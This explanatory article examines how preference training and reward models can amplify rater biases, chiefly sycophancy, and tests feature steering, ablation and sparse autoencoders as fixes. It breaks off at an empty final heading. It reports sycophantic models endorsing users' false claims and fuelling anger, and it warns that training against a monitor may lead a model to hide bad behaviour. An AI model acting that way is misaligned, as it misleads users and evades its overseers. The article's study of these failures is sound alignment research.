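# Human reasoning errors reinforced by language model training, and whether changing internal features can correct them

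## How preference training works and what changing an internal feature means

Companies that build language models tune them on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that people pick. This method helped turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. The model can also learn mistakes in the judgments, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them, look polished, sound confident or reach a conclusion they already believe. Some researchers try to remove the resulting habits by finding the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with a habit, then weakening or deleting it.

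Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a day plan that includes the national parliament. One answer calls this a wonderful idea and gives an itinerary. Another explains that parliament is in Canberra, about three hours away by road. A rater who has forty more comparisons to do and doesn't know Australian geography well prefers the warmer answer. The training data records only which answer the rater preferred, not the reason.

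### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict missing or following words in an enormous body of text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that the training signal at this stage comes from the text itself, not from human annotators. The resulting model continues a text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since human writing contains both.

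In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the pretrained model to reproduce example answers to example prompts. They usually score the model only on its predictions of the answer, so it learns to respond to prompts rather than write them, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on these methods. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, developers could produce a leading model with about 10,000 good examples written by people. They now commonly use about a million, and other language models write most of the answers.

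Preference training comes next and uses comparisons instead of examples. A rater sees two answers and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce this rating to a winner and a loser. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the other answer, and both may be wrong.

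To get from comparisons to a training signal, developers usually build a reward model. This is itself a language model, with one extra layer on top that reads the activity at the end of an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

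The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the comparisons. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the warm answer about Sydney, the best-fitting score difference is log(60/40), or about 0.41. This difference is a reward tilt, which is the amount by which a reward model scores answers showing an error above answers to the same prompt that avoid it.

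The scores then guide the training of the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for the whole procedure, seeks the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new distribution over answers is from the old one, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Lambert describes the penalty as a guard against over-optimisation, where training raises the score but worsens what the score was supposed to measure.

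The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to agree with the mistaken user or correct them, and the tilt is 0.41. With β at 1, the tuned model agrees 60 percent of the time, exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. Lowering β to 0.1 loosens the penalty and raises agreement to about 98 percent, even though the raters preferred agreement only slightly.

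Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, using a loss function designed to reach the same objective. It therefore does not protect the policy from errors in the pairs.

A reward model can also shape answers without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, in which developers then train the model on the winning answers, and notes that the expensive tiers of chat services often use techniques related to best-of-N. Best-of-N selection can also amplify a reward model's bias toward agreement. If the model agrees with the user half the time and the reward model always scores agreement higher, the best of four answers agrees 15 times out of 16, because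 the user sees a correction only when all four answers are corrections.

It is hard to say how much of a current model's training works this way. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT, almost entirely through the stages above, with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Later recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a rater checks a mathematical answer or runs code. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly with verifiable rewards and added preference-based reward models at the end, for general requests. Several 2026 models were made by training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. Lambert writes that the mix of human and AI judges behind the newest models is unknown. Rater errors therefore have little effect on arithmetic, which a program can check, and a good deal more on advice, explanation, tone and anything else a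 program cannot check.

### What counts as an error, and why raters make them

A reasoning error is a systematic departure from a correct or defensible judgment. Psychologists would call some of these errors fallacies and others cognitive biases. The definition includes a rater's habit of choosing the answer that agrees with the user, but excludes accidental clicks and matters of taste, such as liking warm answers or rhyming poems. A taste for warmth becomes an error when it leads the rater to mark a false answer as the better one. The line between taste and error can be hard to draw. For example, a preference for longer answers is sometimes reasonable because the longer answer contains more.

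Raters work fast, often on subjects they know little about, so they lean on cues they can check at a glance. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's long account of its safety research, list the biases from psychology that could affect them:

- primacy and recency effects, which give extra weight to whatever came first or last;
- egocentric bias, the habit of treating one's own view as the standard;
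- self-enhancement bias, or judging in ways that flatter oneself;
- acquiescence bias, a readiness to agree with a statement more or less whatever its content;
- risk aversion, a preference for the safe option even where a gamble is worth more on average;
- myopia, which overweights the near future.

Shah and colleagues suggest that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and so lead reward models to favour sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's view even when it is false or unwise. They also note that reward models score longer answers higher. This could mean that raters like length for its own sake, or that they like information and the reward model has learned to score length instead because the two usually occur together. Tired or indifferent raters would strengthen the effect by using "longer is better" as a shortcut. The biases are well established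 in psychology, but applying them to raters is an inference, and the paper says only that they "likely" affect raters. It adds that the categories overlap and that harder rating tasks may bring out new ones.

More data does not fix this problem. With 100 comparisons, chance alone moves the measured share of raters who prefer the warm answer by about five percentage points either way; with 10,000, by about half a point. The estimate only gets closer to 60 percent, which is already biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors scattered around a stable judgment average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction survives into the reward model, even if every rater works independently. They suggest strain from working conditions as one such shift and offer an audit plan but no measurements yet, though the argument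 holds for any lasting bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) blame the usual assumption that raters are equally reliable on every comparison, because biases appear in some contexts and not others.

Another problem is that honesty, helpfulness, tone, length and the rater's own psychology all end up in one score, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, and training then optimises hard for that score. Rating guidelines only partly help because, in Lambert's view, sycophancy tends to fall outside the criteria people think to write down, whereas wordiness and formatting habits are easier to spot and correct. A rater who typed the sentence about Sydney also has a stake in it, and whether people should judge answers to their own prompts at all is an open question that Lambert traces to the researcher John Schulman.

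### Where a model's error comes from

Finding the same bias in a rater and a model does not by itself prove that one caused the other, because a model can acquire an error in three ways.

A language model may copy a reasoning error from human text. People in that text often go along with a mistaken friend, trust a confident speaker or accept a bad argument for a conclusion they like. A model that learns to predict such text learns to continue it in the same way, before any rater has seen its output.

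A model may learn a reasoning error from the example answers used in instruction tuning. If those answers open by praising the question, the model's answers will too. Language models now write most of these examples, so an error that an older model learned in preference training can also pass to a newer one without any human judgment in between.

Alternatively, the reward model may favor the error because it learned from raters who make the same error. Preference training is to blame only in this case.

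Researchers can start to tell these sources of error apart by asking the model the same questions after each training stage. An error already at full strength after pretraining came from the pretraining text. One that appears with instruction tuning points to the examples, and one that grows only during preference training points to the reward. This comparison is imprecise because a pretrained model may not answer in a usable form, which hides errors, and later training may bring out a tendency that was already there. Researchers can also test the reward model directly, using pairs of answers that differ in the error and as little else as possible, to see whether it scores answers with the error higher. If it does, and the error also grows during preference training, the case that the reward reinforced the error is fairly strong. Two training runs from the same starting point, one with the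 biased preference comparisons and one without, would provide stronger evidence, but few groups can afford this for a large model.

It also matters whether the error is the model's or its reader's, because the two would need different corrections. A model may make an error itself, as when an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls its estimate upward. Or it may exploit a reader's tendency to take confidence and good formatting for accuracy, in which case it can give a persuasive wrong answer without being confused itself. Shah and colleagues give as an example of misalignment an AI system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system "knows" they are wrong, using "knows" loosely enough to cover something like an instinct. In the Sydney case, the network may well still encode Canberra as the capital and write the agreeable itinerary anyway. If the model encodes the right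 fact, a correction only has to make the answer reflect it, but if the model weighs evidence badly, the correction has to change how it weighs evidence.

### Features, and how to change one

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, thousands of entries long in a large model, and each layer of the network reads the list and adds to its values. These numbers are called activations, and the list is called the residual stream.

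A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable property, such as French text or a flattering tone. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, with more of the property present the further an activation extends that way. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, trace the idea to early work on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result near "queen". A network has to represent far more features than there are numbers in an activation. The usual explanation of how it does this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that features overlap but are close enough to perpendicular that they seldom interfere. Both ideas are useful working assumptions, but some differences between behaviours do not show up as a shift along a single direction,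 and Pham and colleagues designed their method to address this limitation.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations from texts that show a behaviour and from texts that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) applies this to almost exactly the Sydney situation. It uses 100 questions in which a user states a wrong belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The experimenters ran both answers through the model, averaged the activations at layer 20 over the words of each answer, and took the mean difference over the 100 pairs. Researchers need to choose the pairs carefully, because any other difference between the two groups also ends up in the direction. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*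 (2026), both texts of a pair end in the same answer token, so that the difference reflects the behaviour and not the choice of a letter or word.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is a direction scaled to length one. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, the sign of α determines whether the model moves toward agreement or away from it, and the size of α determines how strongly it is steered. Ablation sets the feature's activity to zero.

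Three numbers are enough to follow the calculation. Let the agreeing answers average (4, 1, 5) and the correcting answers (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The reading of any activation along v is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its third. Now the model is partway through a new answer, with activation (3, 1, 4):

| | Activation | Reading along v |
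|---|---|---|
| Average of agreeing answers | (4, 1, 5) | 6.4 |
| Average of correcting answers | (1, 1, 1) | 1.4 |
| New answer, unchanged | (3, 1, 4) | 5.0 |
| Steered with α = −3 | (1.2, 1, 1.6) | 2.0 |
| Ablated | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Moved by the same amount along a control direction | (0.6, 1, 5.8) | 5.0 |

Steering brings the reading down to about the level of correcting answers, while ablation takes it below that level, to zero. Steering can also overshoot, because it subtracts 3 whatever the starting point. An answer that already reads 1.4 drops to −1.6, which might mean contradicting a user who is right. The last row shows the control that a careful experiment includes. The control direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) is perpendicular to v, so moving 3 units back along it disturbs the activation as much as steering does but leaves the reading unchanged. If the model's behaviour changes as much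 under the control as under steering, the effect came from the disturbance and not from the feature.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) gave an early demonstration on a model with seven billion parameters. One test question was about living entirely on desserts. With the sycophancy direction added, the model's answer called this a great idea that would save on cooking and cleaning up. With the direction subtracted, the answer declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. This single exchange shows that the method can change an answer, but not how often it does.

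A probe is another way to find a direction. It is a small classifier that takes activations as input and learns to tell the two groups apart, usually by logistic regression. In the example, it might classify any reading above 3.9, halfway between the averages, as an agreeing answer. Its weights also form a direction, which *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses as one of the methods it compares with its own steering. But a direction that detects a property well does not necessarily steer it well, according to the AxBench comparison cited in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026).

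Both methods need someone to name the behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary feature is, by multiplying the activation with learned weights, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction and adds everything up, plus a constant, to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

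‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt version, fᵢ the activity of feature i and dᵢ its direction. The first term punishes bad copies. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature and so pushes most of them to zero. An SAE with the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) in its dictionary could write the activation (3, 1, 4) as 5 of the one plus 1 of the other. Setting the 5 to zero leaves (0, 1, 0), the ablated row of the table.

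Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They found a sycophancy feature, among others. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the originals, so up to 35 percent could be missing. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

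To intervene, researchers can add a multiple of one feature's decoder direction to the original activation, as in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026). They can also combine several features. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) ranks features by how much more active they are on text that shows the behaviour than on neutral text, then builds a direction from the top few. This is meant to change fewer unrelated properties than a plain difference of means would. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from a feature's existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. A sycophancy feature, for example, may only respond to flattery in the text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) stresses that researchers choose SAE features by observing them but then use them to intervene, so the choice needs its own test.

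### Four places to intervene

The same direction can do quite different work depending on where researchers apply it.

1. Inside the reward model. A reward model has activations like any other language model, so researchers can remove the direction that separates agreeing from correcting answers before the scoring layer reads it. If that shrinks the tilt, every policy trained on the scores benefits, and so does best-of-N selection. An error that the policy copied from human text remains, although the reward no longer feeds it.

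2. Inside the policy while it runs. This is steering or ablation as in the table. The model's weights stay as they were and an operator can switch the change off at any moment. It can act on an error whatever its origin, but it has to run with every answer, including answers to users who are right.

3. Inside the policy during training. Researchers hold a feature up or down while training updates the weights, so that the weights adapt to the change, and then take the intervention away. The finished model needs no further help at run time. Shah and colleagues mention the broader idea of using a model's internals to make training updates more targeted, which might also make them cheaper.

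4. In the reward itself. Here nobody edits an activation. A probe or an SAE reads the feature, and the developer subtracts some multiple of the reading from the score. In the running example, agreeing answers score 0.41 higher and read 5 units higher along v, so subtracting about 0.08 per unit cancels the tilt.

If the reward includes the reading, the model can increase its reward by lowering the reading. Training can produce this drop by making the model correct the user, or by shifting the model's activity off the measured direction without changing the itinerary for Sydney. Shah and colleagues warn more generally that using a monitor as a training signal may lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

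## Agreement with the user: how preference training comes to reward it

Researchers have traced sycophancy further through training than any other rater error. For preference training to cause it, people must rate agreement above correction, the reward must reflect that preference, and optimising the reward must make the model agree more often. Each of these steps occurs under some conditions but not others.

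### How people rate agreement

People generally rate an assistant higher when it sides with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic answers. The paper's explanation is that people like to see themselves as generous, honourable and morally upstanding, and so seek out conversations that confirm this view.

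This preference has limits. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective assistant with an ordinary baseline, a mildly sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. Participants rated the objective assistant lowest on respect. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But the baseline had the highest averages of all four, so adding flattery did not increase satisfaction or trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit with answers that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived warmth generally peaked at the middle level, where answers were supportive but still somewhat balanced, and in most conditions it fell once answers became openly flattering.

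People seem to mark down criticism more than they reward flattery. A reward model that has seen few examples of gross flattery might learn only that more agreement earns higher ratings, and keep rewarding agreement past the point where people stop liking it.

### What preference data rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to examine the training data itself in detail, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They began by testing five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

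Developers had tuned all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Each property φᵢ took the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted

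P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference written as a sum of named properties. The weight αᵢ measures how much a property matters when the others are equal. The fitted formula predicted 71.3 percent of human choices on pairs it had not seen, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some variants of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single property changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the data rewarded agreement only mildly.

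Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreement and accuracy conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers endorsing each one, picking the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated these answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without fact-checking tools also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not written the prompts, so loyalty to their own opinions can't fully explain the result, and many of them probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

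Agreement is often the right response, and a count of agreeable answers doesn't separate warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated the two in three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The figures below give the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

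| Gap in percentage points | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. In hh-rlhf, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement was much weaker on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, supports that idea, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even from a dataset full of deserved agreement, a model may learn simply that agreement earns reward.

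Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds they measured. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. The same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers when a request for truthfulness was placed before the conversation, so the original was missing some more accurate answers.

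### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when optimisation raises agreement and when it lowers it. Their analysis assumes that training reaches its ideal solution. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Let s be the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/β, so that training weights each answer's old probability by e^(s·r). The share of agreeing answers after training is therefore the average of A·e^(s·r) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z, the average of e^(s·r). Subtracting the old share, which is the average of A, gives

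change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have the higher exponentiated rewards. Since Z is always positive, the covariance alone decides whether agreement rises or falls. And because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take the form

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(s·r) among agreeing and correcting answers.

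Suppose 20 percent of the starting model's answers agree with the user, every agreeing answer scores 1.0 and every correcting answer scores 0.5. At strength 1, m₁ is e¹, or 2.72, m₀ is e^0.5, or 1.65, and Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1.65, or 1.86. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.16 × 1.07 / 1.86, or about 9 percentage points, to 29 percent. At strength 4, the same scores raise it to 65 percent.

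For weak optimisation, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, and the change is roughly

s · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

The difference in the last bracket is the reward tilt. In the example, the approximation predicts 28 percent agreement at strength 1, where the true value is 29 percent, but only 52 percent at strength 4, where the true value is 65 percent.

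The factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase in agreement small when the starting model rarely agrees with the false claim. If it agrees once in a thousand answers, the same rewards at strength 4 raise that to about seven in a thousand. Preference training of this kind mostly amplifies an error that the model already makes some of the time.

Under stronger optimisation, rare answers with very high scores can outweigh the average, as Shapira and colleagues show with a counterexample. In the running example, if agreeing answers still score 1.0 but nine out of ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5, the mean for correcting answers is still 0.5. At strength 0.2, agreement rises slightly to about 21 percent, as the tilt predicts, but at strength 1 it falls to 4 percent because training now strongly favours the rare high-scoring corrections. The reverse can also happen: corrections score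 higher on average, but a few very persuasive sycophantic answers come to dominate as training continues. An audit that reports only mean scores would miss both effects.

Best-of-N selection has a similar formula, in which the change equals N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1). U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the one in question, so a large N puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring answers.

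### How raters' choices produce the tilt

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward tilt to mixed pairs, comparisons in which a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. For each mixed pair, the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer can be converted to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the tilt equals the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. A tilt of 0.5, as in the example, corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer about 62 percent of the time.

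Even if most raters prefer agreement, training may not increase it. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is absurd and does so 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54 percent of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.6 for the absurd one, for a weighted average of −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average, and very light training reduces it. At strength 1, however, training has almost eliminated the absurd answers, and the plausible ones raise agreement from 20 percent to about 25 percent.

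Real raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. For instance, they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single score can represent. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt still has the expected sign if the average log-odds are large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the tilt is at most 0.22 below the average log-odds. When the fit is poor, the guarantee no longer holds, and they construct a case in which average log-odds of +0.32 lead to a tilt of −0.07.

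### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive tilt is, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, using different instructions for each group. They then scored all 128 answers with three public reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

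The three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and favoured correction on the rest. The share of prompts favouring agreement was similar for all three, so the larger models did no better. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous reply.

The tilt also predicted the direction of change when Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to a separate instruction-tuned model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. This could explain why Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy move in both directions, since the net effect depends on the mix of prompts. A version of the instruction-tuned model that had gone through reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the original. But it was a ready-made public model, so the comparison doesn't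 show that the increase came from the tilt measured on these three reward models.

The 30 to 40 percent figure is a rough estimate. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to this style, and they did not control for length or tone. In one of the prompts they show, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour, so there is nothing to correct. Companies also use much larger reward models than these, trained on private data.

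### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

The formula for the change in agreement also gives a correction. Subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false claim. This multiplies m₁ by e^(−sλ) and leaves m₀ as it was. Agreement stays at its starting level when the two are equal, so

λ = log(m₁/m₀) / s

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller. In the example λ is 0.5, at strength 1 and at strength 4 alike, because all the answers in a group have the same score. With more varied scores, the right penalty changes with the strength of training.

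Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model did, this correction yields the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. Within each group of answers, the penalty doesn't change the rewards for clarity, relevance or anything else. It only prevents an increase in agreement, so the original 20 percent of answers that agree remain. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, they also derive a single value for all prompts, which holds agreement steady on average but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others.

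They did not train a model with the penalty, so nobody has measured how much of the benefit remains in practice. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, perhaps another language model or a probe on the activations. It also requires a way to tell when the user is wrong, or it would punish the model for confirming that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often only hint at what they believe, and a neutral answer can look like a mild endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards answers that agree in ways the detector misses.

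### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and choose the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters a lot, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it.

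The differences between the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded loosely fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users, showed the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their topics, raters, instructions and competing models, and any of these could produce the gap. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

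When users rate a product's responses, they are judging replies to their own messages. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model as overly flattering and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

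According to the second account, the update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

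This could happen without any signal being strongly sycophantic, because when developers add reward signals together, the reward tilts add in the same proportions. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting the user 0.3 higher than agreeing, and the user signal scores agreeing 0.5 higher than correcting. If the user signal has less than 37.5 percent of the total weight, the combined reward is higher for correction and training reduces sycophancy. Above that point, training increases it.

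OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results. The trial relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the answers had improved.

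The episode is good evidence that a change in reward signals can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic within one update. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data in particular was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account includes a comparison that removed one change at a time.

AI raters can also push a model towards agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model score answers using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model on the scores. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that emphasised these values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised agreement and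 sometimes lowered it.

### How much was there before preference training

This evidence doesn't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from preference training. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every training stage for three open models whose developers published the intermediate versions. The first of its three benchmarks measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The second measures how often the model gives the same opinion as a user who has described their views. The third measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing when they ask for personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers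 after instruction tuning and then after preference training.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, it made no difference or reduced it. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in opinion agreement after instruction tuning came from the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which added 11.7 points without using human comparisons.

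The kinds of sycophancy seem to have different origins. All three models were most likely to abandon a correct answer straight after pretraining, which suggests that they learned to do this from the pretraining text. Social sycophancy rose from between 41 and 53 percent after pretraining to between 75 and 84 percent by the end of instruction tuning. The pretraining figures are the least certain because pretrained models often give malformed answers.

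Yang and colleagues also extracted a sycophancy direction from each model and scored the training examples by how far they extended along it. The preferred answers in the comparison data scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so the comparisons did push towards sycophancy. But the instruction-tuning examples scored about as high on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. The four highest-scoring datasets were all instruction-tuning sets, and those built around personas tended to score high. The researchers caution that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

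These results are hard to reconcile with the common claim that human feedback is the main source of sycophancy, at least in models of this size. They fit Shapira and colleagues' measurements better. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, preference training should raise sycophancy on some benchmarks and lower it on others.

The study does not completely rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. The largest of its three models has eight billion parameters, and all three learned directly from fixed pairs of answers, using DPO or a similar method, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic optimised GPT-4o and Claude 2 against reward signals. Larger models with longer reinforcement learning may respond differently. In addition, frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, so some of the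 sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning may have started with human raters. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot test it, because the companies behind those models don't publish the details of their training.

### Sycophancy in current models

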